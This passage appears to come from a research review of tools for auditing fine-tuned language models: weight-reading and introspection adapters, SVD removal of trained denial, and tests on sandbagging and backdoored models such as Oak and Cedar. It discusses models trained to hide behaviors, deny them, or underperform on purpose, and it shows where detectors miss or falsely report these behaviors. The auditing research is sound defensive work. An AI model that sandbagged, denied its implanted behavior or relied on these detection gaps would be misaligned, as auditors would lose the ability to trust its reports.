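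SVD can also help an auditor question a model. The AuditBench researchers trained one adapter for the behavior and another for denial, then added the two weight changes together. If the behavior is the stronger change, keeping only the strongest component of each matrix might preserve it and remove the denial. The auditor could then ask the altered model about itself. Whether this works depends on how the two changes overlap:

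```
 behavior      denial         sum       strongest component

[ 4  0 ]     [ 0  0 ]     [ 4  0 ]     [ 4  0 ]
[ 0  0 ]  +  [ 0  3 ]  =  [ 0  3 ]     [ 0  0 ]

[ 4  0 ]     [ 0  3 ]     [ 4  3 ]     [ 4  3 ]
[ 0  0 ]  +  [ 0  0 ]  =  [ 0  0 ]     [ 0  0 ]
```

In the upper case, the strongest component contains the behavior and none of the denial. In the lower case, both changes have the same output direction, so their sum has only one component, and keeping it preserves both the behavior and the denial. Ordinary training does not guarantee the upper case.

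Early results with this method on AuditBench are very good for models that learned from documents, but not for models that learned from conversations. This fits Sheshadri and colleagues' finding that, before denial training, the document-trained models frequently confessed, while most of the conversation-trained models did not confess reliably. Removing the denial helps only if the model would otherwise describe its behavior. The method requires few resources and is worth comparing with trained adapters, although AuditBench may suit it unusually well because each model has one implanted behavior.

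### Cost and access

The methods differ in what an auditor needs and in how much preparation each base model requires.

| Method | Access needed | Preparation for each base model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | Sending prompts | None |
| Prefilling, user sampling, text completion | Control over the exact text the model receives | None |
| SVD without a trained reader | The weight difference | None |
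| DIT or introspection adapter | Attaching an adapter to the fine-tuned model and running it | Hundreds or thousands of labeled models, then adapter training |
| LoRAcle | The weight difference | Thousands of LoRAs, then reader training |

An outside auditor who can only chat with a model cannot use most of these methods. A company that keeps its weights private could still attach an adapter to its own models, or let an auditor do so under supervision. Even some probing tools, such as user sampling and text completion, need more than a normal chat interface because they bypass the format in which the model usually receives messages.

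Most of the work in using a trained describer comes at the start, which Shenoy and colleagues list as a limitation of their method. They used 682 training models. That is about 68 for each model examined if an auditor examines ten, and about one for every 15 if a company examines the 10,000 fine-tuned versions of one base model that it hosts.

Probing needs no preparation, but the auditor has to repeat the investigation for every model. In one pass over the 56 AuditBench models, with 16 runs per model, the agent alone uses about 22 million tokens. Sheshadri and colleagues found full runs too expensive to use for testing every change to a tool. Han and colleagues argue for reading weights directly because running every model is expensive at scale and the results depend on the choice of prompts.

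Auditors with a trained describer would still need to probe the model, because a description is only a claim about the model, while a reply that shows the behavior is direct evidence. An auditor with thousands of models could use an adapter or a weight reader to decide which ones to investigate, then do the more expensive probing on those. This would save money only if the describer rarely missed a problem and didn't flag too many harmless models.

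## How often do they report changes that are not there?

Introspection adapters and LoRAcles both invent changes, according to their developers, who haven't reported how often this happens for models that have nothing to report. The closest available figure covers one kind of false report. In 15.8% of its answers about a group of AuditBench models, an introspection adapter falsely claimed that they deliberately underperform. A newer method, the Imprint Reader, is trained partly on empty changes to teach it to answer that nothing happened, but its developers haven't reported how often it gives that answer.

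### Why a trained reader always has something to report

Every model used to train DIT adapters, introspection adapters and LoRAcles had been deliberately taught something, and every correct answer described what the model had been taught. In the training data released with *LoRAcles*, for example, each LoRA was trained on 1 to 22 documents. An answer such as "nothing changed" is therefore wrong in every training example, and the loss pushes its probability toward zero.

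This matters when the reader meets a weight difference that it can't interpret. The loss is lowest when the probability of each answer matches how often that answer is correct for inputs that look the same to the reader. Suppose that c training examples look uninformative and have the label "nothing changed", while u examples look equally uninformative but contain a real change. The best probability is then

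P(nothing changed) = c / (c + u)

and the remaining probability goes to the labels of the u examples. If u is 100, adding 100 unmodified models to the training set raises the result from 0 to 50%. If the training set contains no unmodified models, c is 0, and the reader does best by guessing among the behaviors it was trained on. This describes an ideal learner. A real adapter starts from a language model that readily calls itself an ordinary assistant, so it may still do so sometimes.

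Some training labels probably increase false reports, because they describe behaviors the model may not have. This can happen with rare-quirk models that never showed their habit in testing, and with averaged models that lost one of their two behaviors. Shenoy and colleagues didn't check whether leaving out those rare-quirk models reduced false reports. Boëlle and colleagues' test models all have something to report, so we can't tell from their scores whether averaging increases false reports.

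Boëlle and colleagues also suggest that an adapter could certify fine-tuned models that developers release publicly. To do that, the adapter would have to recognize when a model has nothing to report, but its training includes no such models.

### Reports about unmodified models

Shenoy and colleagues found that their adapter tends to report behaviors from its training set even when a model has none of them. This happens most with the unmodified base model, where many of the reports are false in this way. They added preference training to discourage false reports, but it evidently did not eliminate them. They suggest better preference training, calibration, or some way for the adapter to abstain.

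The base model is a particularly clear test because its weight difference is zero, so any reported change must be false. But the questions also cover the model's general behavior, so an adapter could answer some of them correctly by describing how the base model usually behaves.

*LoRAcles* says that its readers are "prone to hallucinations". The random-token control described earlier doesn't measure this, because it tests how much probability the reader assigns to a prepared answer, not whether the reader would decline to answer.

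The code published with *LoRAcle* also makes an empty change hard to recognize. It adds a tiny constant to each matrix to keep the calculation stable, extracts the 16 strongest directions, and rescales them all to the same strength. If the weight difference is zero, only the constant remains, so the reader receives 5,376 arbitrary directions at full strength, as if the fine-tuning had changed something. The reader would probably still give a fluent description, because it was never trained on an empty change.

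### The sandbagging test

The best measurements of false reports concern sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. They use Oak and Cedar, two models by Jordan Taylor and colleagues from a UK AI Security Institute game in which one team trained models to sandbag and another tried to identify them. Ten detection methods, including prompting, probes of the models' internals and further training to bring out hidden abilities, all failed to identify the sandbagging models reliably. Shenoy and colleagues then tried an introspection adapter.

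The adapter's descriptions usually had the wrong details, so the researchers used a looser measure. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each answer claimed any form of deliberate underperformance, suppressed ability or behavior that depends on a password. Such claims appeared in 33.0% of the answers about Oak and Cedar and 15.8% of the answers about AuditBench models that don't sandbag. The rate for Oak and Cedar was higher than for any group of non-sandbagging models tested.

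The 15.8% counts only false reports of sandbagging. If the adapter falsely reports a fondness for tidal pools, that answer is scored as correct because it doesn't mention sandbagging, so the overall rate of false reports could be much higher.

The 15.8% is also higher than the roughly 5% expected from guessing in proportion to the training set, since 28 of the 582 models in the adapter's seven training categories sandbag. The broad measure may explain part of the difference. For example, a made-up report about adding errors when asked to fix spelling might count as deliberate underperformance, although it resembles a backdoor from the training set. The adapter's training also left out the benign roleplay models, and an adapter trained without them seems more likely to report harmful behavior.

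The 33.0% rate may be optimistic, since Shenoy and colleagues included the sandbagging category partly because it improved the results on these two models. On the other hand, the rate excludes some true reports, because Oak also has decoy habits and the adapter often reported those instead of the sandbagging.

The researchers warn that Oak and Cedar may share some incidental feature with the sandbagging models used in training, such as a similar response style. The adapter could then be reacting to this feature rather than to sandbagging. They also note that rates might vary more across a wider set of comparison models. All the comparison models here have hidden behaviors of their own, so it is unknown how often the adapter would report sandbagging in an ordinary customer-service model.

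### What one report is worth

Even if both rates are accurate, a single report is weak evidence when sandbagging is uncommon. As an illustration, suppose that 5% of the models an auditor examines are sandbaggers. Out of 1,000 models, 50 sandbag and 950 don't. If the auditor collects one answer from each, the expected numbers of sandbagging claims are

```
sandbaggers:    50 × 0.330 =  16.5
other models:  950 × 0.158 = 150.1

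share of claims that are true: 16.5 / 166.6 ≈ 10%
```

A model's claim that it sandbags doubles the estimated chance that it does, from 5% to about 10%, but about nine in ten such claims are still false. If half of the models sandbagged, the same claim would be right 68% of the time. A report's value therefore depends heavily on how common the behavior is, which an auditor usually doesn't know.

Collecting more answers from each model could help a great deal. Suppose every sandbagger makes the claim in 33.0% of its answers, every other model makes it in 15.8%, and the answers are independent. If the auditor collected 100 answers per model and flagged any model with at least 25 claims, they would catch about 48 of the 50 sandbaggers and wrongly flag about 11 of the other models. About 80% of the flagged models would be sandbaggers.

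But 15.8% is an average, and the false claims may be concentrated in a few models. In an extreme case, a fifth of the non-sandbagging models would make the claim in 79% of their answers, and the rest never would. The average would still be 15.8%, but the auditor would wrongly flag 190 models, and only about 20% of the flagged models would be sandbaggers. Collecting more answers from each model wouldn't correct this, because the adapter would keep making the same mistake about the same models.

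### Adding empty changes to the training

If a reader invents changes because it never trained on an unchanged model, it makes sense to include unchanged models in its training. Chen, Lin and Shao (2026) did this in *Imprint Reader*. Their Reader is a complete copy of Qwen3-14B, and they trained all of its weights to describe changes, whereas DIT trains only a small adapter. To read a fine-tuned model's weight difference, they "mount" it by adding it to the Reader's weights, then ask the Reader what the change contains.

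Chen and colleagues present this as the reverse of attaching an adapter to a fine-tuned model, but the order doesn't affect the combined weights, as with DIT. The more important differences are that the Reader's own change can have any rank and that its training includes changes with nothing to describe.

For each training example, the program mounts a frozen weight difference, asks a general question, and calculates the same kind of loss as DIT. It then works out how to adjust the Reader's weights, removes the weight difference, and updates the Reader. The program picks the question from a pool of 224 without regard to what the mounted model learned. The question might ask for a summary of the new knowledge, but it doesn't hint at the subject.

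The changes come from two collections. For the facts, a language model extracted statements from eight benchmarks, including SimpleQA and Humanity's Last Exam, and wrote eight differently worded question-and-answer pairs for each. Chen and colleagues kept a fact only if the base model could answer the question after fine-tuning but not before.

*Training language models to describe their own weight changes* starts with 10,000 generated descriptions of behaviors in seven categories, such as reasoning habits, decision preferences and personas. Each behavior it keeps has eight sample exchanges in which the user's message gives no hint of the behavior. It also drops 495 behaviors that the fine-tuning failed to implant, so the Reader should have fewer training labels that describe something the model doesn't do.

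They fine-tuned a separate LoRA for each fact and behavior, with ranks from 16 to 256, and trained the Reader on 8,592 of each kind. They tested it on another 100 of each. Every training batch contained 64 examples:

| Mounted change | Examples per batch | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| A LoRA that learned a fact | 24 | The fact |
| A LoRA that learned a behavior | 24 | A description of the behavior |
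| All zeros | 8 | No new knowledge or behavior |
| Random noise | 8 | No specific knowledge or behavior |

A quarter of the examples therefore teach the Reader to abstain. Its loss on the zeros and the noise fell quickly, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the fairly fixed wording of the correct answers. They don't report how often the finished Reader abstains on either, or how often it describes a change that isn't there.

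These controls may also be too easy. Mounting zeros leaves the Reader unchanged, and random noise lacks the structure of a trained LoRA, so the Reader can learn to recognize both without learning when to abstain on a real fine-tune. In the formula above, c is still 0 for trained LoRAs that the Reader can't interpret, so its training rewards guessing on them. A harmless model trained to answer questions about a company's products would be a harder test, because its weights have a real, structured change but it has no odd behavior to report.

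A better control would be a model fine-tuned only on ordinary conversations and labeled as having no unusual behavior. The training data for introspection adapters already includes plenty of ordinary conversations, so such models would be easy to build.

### How well the Imprint Reader describes real changes

Chen and colleagues collected 100 answers for each of the 200 test LoRAs and counted a LoRA as a success if at least one answer was right. The Reader succeeded on 2% of the facts and 16% of the behaviors.

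Under this measure, the Reader gets many attempts at each behavior or fact and succeeds if any one of them is correct. The share of all its answers about behaviors that were correct is therefore between 0.16%, if it gave only one correct answer for each of the 16 successful behaviors, and 16%, if every answer about those behaviors was correct. For facts, the share is between 0.02% and 2%. An auditor who read a single answer would almost certainly get a wrong or incomplete description, or an abstention. Chen and colleagues don't say how many failures were of each kind, so the low success rates don't directly give a rate of false reports.

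The Reader uses the mounted weights to some extent. Chen and colleagues measured the probability of the correct description with the matching LoRA, with a LoRA that had learned a different fact or behavior, and with nothing mounted. They asked four questions for each of the 200 test items. The matching LoRA lowered the loss by 0.1255 per token compared with a mismatched one, which makes each token about 13% more likely. This advantage appeared at all 12 points they tested during training.

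For a description of 20 tokens, this adds up to a factor of about 12, which is large enough to detect in an average over many descriptions but far too small to single out one behavior among thousands. In a similar test on other LoRAs, the Qwen3-Coder LoRAcle's advantage was 0.87 per token.

Mounting the matching LoRA lowered the loss by 0.2227 compared with mounting nothing, and even a swapped LoRA lowered it by 0.0972. The abstention training may explain part of this, because it trained the Reader to report no change when nothing is mounted, which makes every specific description less likely in that case.

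Chen and colleagues also use the Reader's gradients to edit the original Qwen3-14B, for instance to make it refuse harmful requests more often.

### Why the scores are so far below DIT's

On Qwen3-4B, a DIT adapter names 87 of 100 hidden topics almost exactly on its first attempt. The Imprint Reader does far worse, even though it has a larger base model, more than three times as many weight differences to learn from, and 100 attempts per model. But the two tests differ in several ways.

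| | DIT: topics | DIT: headlines | Imprint Reader: facts | Imprint Reader: behaviors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | A word or short phrase | A sentence about an event | A complete factual statement | A sentence about a tendency |
| Fine-tuning data per model | 270 replies | 100 stories | 8 question-and-answer pairs | 8 sample exchanges |
| Question | Asks for the topic | Asks for the headline | General | General |
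| Answers scored per model | 1 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Result | Average grade 4.76 of 5 | Average grade 4.22 of 5 | 2% with a correct answer | 16% with a correct answer |

The scoring is much stricter for the Reader. Its judge, a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, can give 0, 0.2, 0.8 or 1, and only the two higher scores count as correct. For a fact, the answer has to include the subject, what is said about it, and every necessary detail. An answer that only names the right subject gets at most 0.2. The judge also has to quote the part of the answer that contains the statement. Goel and colleagues and Shenoy and colleagues used judges that were more lenient about missing details.

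But scoring can't explain most of the gap. The 87 topics got the highest grade, so they would probably pass a strict judge too. Even among the headlines, which are full sentences, 46 of 100 got the highest grade. Some of these might fail under the Reader's rules because of invented details, but it is unlikely that nearly all would.

The targets probably matter more. Each of DIT's test models was trained on many texts about a single subject, which makes that subject prominent. A model trained on eight rewordings of one question to learn a single fact is less likely to bring up that fact elsewhere. The behaviors in the Reader's test include ways of reasoning and making decisions, which may not have a subject. The DIT-like method that Swadha and colleagues tried also did poorly on adapters trained only on sample answers.

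The prompts also make the Reader's task harder because they are less specific than DIT's fixed question about a topic or headline, and they require the Reader to determine whether there is any change to describe.

The training procedure could also be partly responsible. The Reader's learning rate of 0.0001 is ten times the rate that Goel and colleagues used to fine-tune all of a model's weights, and such large updates might have damaged abilities that the Reader needs. The abstention examples might have made the Reader too reluctant to describe changes that are hard to read. Chen and colleagues didn't train a second Reader without those examples, so it isn't clear whether the examples reduced false reports, correct reports or both.

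## What information do the trained readers use?

DIT and introspection adapters probably work from the fine-tuned model's activations rather than its weights. It is less clear how they do this, and Goel and colleagues call it an open question whether their adapter acts mainly on weights or activations.

There are three plausible accounts of what information the adapter uses. It could interpret the weight difference itself, much as a LoRAcle does. It could detect activations that the changed weights already produce when the model reads a question about its training. Or it could trigger a weak form of the implanted behavior inside the model and make the model name it. In the basketball model, for example, the adapter might recreate the internal state that the right SEP code normally produces, then make the model answer "the NBA" instead of comparing things to basketball.

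### An adapter never receives the weights

In each layer, a fine-tuned model with an adapter computes Wx + δx + BAx. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) points out that the adapter's term, BAx, depends only on the layer's input x. The adapter can therefore respond only to the effects of weight changes in earlier layers, which are already part of x, and can't read the values in δ directly.

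For example, a rank-1 change with A = (0.5, 0, −1) and B = (1, 0, 2) adds nothing when the input is (2, 1, 1), because multiplying the input by A gives 0. Later layers then receive no sign of the change. If the adapter shifts the activations in an earlier layer so that the input becomes (2, 1, 0), multiplying by A gives 1, the change adds (1, 0, 2), and later layers can respond to it. The adapter has made the change detectable without reading A or B. In practice this is much harder, because one adapter has to work on thousands of different weight differences.

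The same paper proposes a "delta-aware" adapter that receives Wx and δx as separate inputs. The fine-tuned model's LoRA already calculates δx, so this doesn't require running the model twice. The adapter would have more direct access to what the fine-tuning contributes, but still only for the question it is answering.

Two earlier results are also evidence against weight reading. Introspection adapters sometimes described behaviors of their own base model, where there was no weight difference to read. DIT adapters never named a three-digit code, although the weights must encode something about the code because the model responds to it. This failure makes more sense if the adapter works from activations, since the question it receives doesn't include the code. But the code might also be hard to decode from the weights.

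### What very small adapters can do

Shenoy and colleagues tested how small an introspection adapter can be. They trained several versions for Qwen3-14B on six categories of behavior and tested them on eight. The smallest was a bias vector, a fixed list of numbers added to the residual stream at layer 20, halfway through the network. With it, the model gave correct reports 2.38 times as often as without an adapter. Qwen3 models without an adapter were correct less than 10% of the time in the group's other tests, so most answers were probably still wrong with the vector.

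Even so, the result is informative, because the vector is the same for every fine-tuned model. It therefore can't contain a description of a particular model's behavior or compute one from the activations. If adding the vector makes more reports correct, the fine-tuned model must already be able to use the information in them.

A rank-1 adapter in a single layer reached 68.9% of the performance of the full adapter, which has rank 16 and covers all layers. The rank-1 adapter can only add one fixed direction at varying strengths, so it has very little capacity to compute which of several hundred behaviors a model has. Shenoy and colleagues conclude that their adapters mostly bring out an ability the model already has. They also expect the gap between simple and larger adapters to shrink as base models improve.

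Bozoukov and colleagues found something similar for models that report their behavior without an adapter. They measured how fine-tuning shifted the activations, then added the main direction of that shift to the original model's activations without changing any weights. The share of self-aware answers was at most nine percentage points lower than with the fine-tuned weights.

Unlike the introspection adapter's vector, each of these vectors encodes a specific behavior. The directions for risky choices and insecure code were almost unrelated. The two sets of results are consistent if fine-tuning creates a direction for the behavior and the adapter helps the model put that direction into words.

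The adapter's position also matters. Shenoy and colleagues found that single-layer adapters work best near the middle of the network. They suggest that the adapter switches the model into an "introspection mode" and must do so while enough layers remain to shape the answer. Very early layers may not yet represent anything as abstract as a behavior.

Goel and colleagues' plots appear to show a different pattern. Across the 36 layers of Qwen3-4B, the DIT adapter's changes are larger in the second half, as are those of the hidden-topic models. But their adapter covers every layer, and a large change isn't necessarily an important one. The hidden-topic changes are also distributed differently from model to model, so the information the adapter uses probably isn't in one fixed place.

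### Is the behavior already active, or does the adapter set it off?

Shenoy and colleagues looked inside a model for signs of one behavior, adding a caution label about hazards and protective gear to every sentence. They compiled about 1,650 vocabulary tokens related to the behavior and used the logit lens, which shows which words an intermediate activation would favor if the network ended there. Without an adapter, some of these tokens ranked highly in the intermediate layers, both while the model read the question and while it answered, but they faded before the last layers and the model didn't report the behavior. With a rank-1 adapter at layer 20, the tokens ranked higher, appeared at more positions and lasted to the final layer at one position.

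This suggests the behavior is already active and the adapter only has to strengthen it. However, this is one example, and an ordinary assistant may also use words about safety when it describes itself. Running the same analysis on a model without the caution labels would show how many of the tokens appear by default.

The hidden-topic models are a harder case because their training penalized any visible sign of the topic when the trigger code was absent. A reader of Goel and colleagues' work suggested that the DIT adapter first imitates the trigger and then makes the model name the concepts this activates. The reader worried that this works only because every trigger has the same form, so one imitation works for all the models. The adapter also succeeded with zero-width spaces, which makes a narrow version of this concern unlikely, but two kinds of trigger are too few to rule out a broader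 one.

The reader also proposed replacing the adapter with a single added activation and checking whether it resembles the activations that real triggers produce. One of the researchers replied that an added activation might be as hard to interpret as their earlier soft prompts. Shenoy's bias vector shows that such a replacement can partly work, at least on other behaviors, but the group don't report comparing it with any trigger.

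The best evidence that a model can name a behavior once it is active comes from a different kind of adapter. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) train a separate adapter for each model they examine, using that model's own fine-tuning data. They compute a direction for the behavior by subtracting the model's average activations on ordinary prompts from its average activations on the fine-tuning prompts. They then train the adapter to keep this direction active while the model answers general questions about itself.

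One model replies in French when the prompt contains a hidden token. If the adapter only activated the French direction, the model might answer in French instead of reporting that it switches to French. The training therefore includes a second term that keeps the activations close to those of a coherent description in English. The method detected all seven hidden behaviors in the tests. When the researchers used a random direction with similar geometry, the model did not report its behavior.

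This shows that it is possible to set off a behavior and name it, but not that DIT or introspection adapters do so. Kutsyk and Zieliński supply the direction, whereas the other adapters have to bring out the behavior without being given its direction. On the same set of models, an introspection adapter's rate of correct reports ranged from 100% to zero. Where the rate was near zero, more than 95% of the adapter's answers described wrong behaviors. DIT also failed on many full-parameter Qwen models that talked about their topics when given the code, so its adapter doesn't always set off a behavior that the model has.

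*Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) describes a test that could help decide between the accounts. The test scores a model's reports about its internal states on new text, then scores them again when those states are altered. A model that does well only on the first part has a "causal bypass", meaning it gets the right answer without relying on the state it describes. With the basketball model, researchers could suppress activations related to basketball and see whether the adapter still answers "the NBA". They could also insert activations related to chess and see whether the answer changes.

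### Narrow fine-tuning may make behaviors unusually easy to read

If adapters work from activations, their success may depend on how strongly researchers imprint a behavior on those activations. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 narrowly fine-tuned models in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 unrelated texts, averaged the difference between their activations at each of the first five tokens, and translated these averages into words. For a model that had learned to love cats from lists of numbers, the words included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When they added the difference to the model's activations and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model wrote about "cozy cat coffee".

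The researchers gave such results to a GPT-5 agent and let it send five prompts to both versions of each model. The agent identified at least the broad purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models. An agent without the results did so for only 39%, even with 50 prompts.

Minder and colleagues attribute the traces to overfitting. If every fine-tuning document is about baking cakes, a model can lower its loss by making text about baking more likely after any prompt. To test this, they took the part of each fine-tuned model's activations that lay along the trace and replaced it with the original model's values. All three models they tested then got worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents, and two got better at predicting ordinary text. Almost any replacement of this kind did some damage to the third model, so its result on ordinary text is hard to interpret.

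An adapter that relied on such traces would work on models with one narrow behavior but might fail on models from ordinary development, since Minder and colleagues found little or no trace after broad chat fine-tuning. This objection applies especially to DIT's news models, because each one was trained on 100 stories about a single event.

Mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data weakens the traces. Adding just 4,000 ordinary texts to 40,000 fine-tuning documents weakened them substantially. When there were as many ordinary texts as fine-tuning documents, the agents no longer averaged above 2 on a five-point scale, where 2 means identifying the core topic. In Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest addition reduced the trace to the level of the comparison texts, but the model also learned the intended false facts less well.

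Shenoy and colleagues cite this problem as the reason for their controls, which address it better for some categories than for others. In the rare-quirk data, ordinary replies outnumber those with the quirk by more than five to one, well above the equal mix at which the agents failed. Ordinary replies make up less than half of the backdoor and regular quirk data, and the heuristic data contain none. These ratios are only a rough guide, because Minder and colleagues mixed web text with synthetic documents, whereas the models used to train the adapter learned from chat replies.

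The covertly fine-tuned models are some evidence that introspection adapters do more than identify a constant trace left by training. Encryption is the most consistent feature of these models' harmful training data, but the adapter reported compliance with harmful requests rather than the cipher. This evidence is weaker because the adapter tends to report harm in general.

A more direct check would be to measure the trace in each test model on unrelated text, then see whether the adapter's accuracy falls as the trace gets weaker. Researchers would also have to measure how often each model shows its behavior, because a weak trace can mean the model didn't learn much.

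### Does this count as introspection?

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) define introspection strictly. A model knows a fact about itself by introspection if it reports the fact correctly and a stronger model, given the first model's training data and the same question, does not. In one experiment, they trained Llama 3.1 70B to predict properties of its own answers, such as whether it would give an even or odd number. They trained GPT-4o on the same number of examples to predict Llama's answers. Llama had a 17% accuracy advantage over GPT-4o.

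Most reports of implanted behaviors would fail this test. A stronger model could easily name the topic from the basketball fan's 270 replies, so "the NBA" is not an introspective answer under this definition, even if the adapter got it entirely from the model's activations. The cat-loving model would be a better test case because its training data contain only numbers. Kutsyk and Zieliński's adapters also reported broad misalignment that was not obvious from the fine-tuning data, which comes closer to meeting the definition. Kutsyk and Zieliński would still need to show that a stronger model couldn't predict the misalignment from the same data.

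Shenoy and colleagues do not claim that their adapters achieve introspection in Binder's sense, and leave the question to future work. Goel and colleagues use the word more broadly, for a model's ability to understand and describe aspects of its own computation. They argue that any information about a weight difference is privileged internal knowledge by construction. On this view, a correct DIT answer counts as introspection almost automatically, even if the same answer could be obtained from the fine-tuning data.

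*Me, Myself, and π* (2026) defines introspection as a model's hidden reasoning about its own policy, meaning how it would act. A model that triggered a behavior internally and then named it would come fairly close to meeting this definition. This process also resembles what Binder and colleagues call self-simulation, where a model internally computes its answer to a prompt and then reports a property of that answer.

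*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) argues that a model may predict itself better than an outside model does simply because the two differ in training data or built-in tendencies. A fairer outside model to compare with an adapter would be a second copy of the same base model, trained to describe behaviors from the fine-tuning data.

Weight-reading models such as *LoRAcles* do not introspect under any of these definitions, because they never run the model they describe. Their success shows that the weights contain the information, provided that the readers use the weights. Kabra and colleagues found that such use isn't guaranteed. When their language model failed to calculate a small network's whole feed-forward step, the normalization weights had received a disproportionate share of the training signal, and the main matrices had received comparatively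 little. For the Qwen3-Coder version of *LoRAcle*, the test with another LoRA's tokens is good evidence that the reader uses its input. If such a reader could describe a behavior as accurately as the fine-tuned model with an adapter, the model's own report would not show that it had special access to that behavior.
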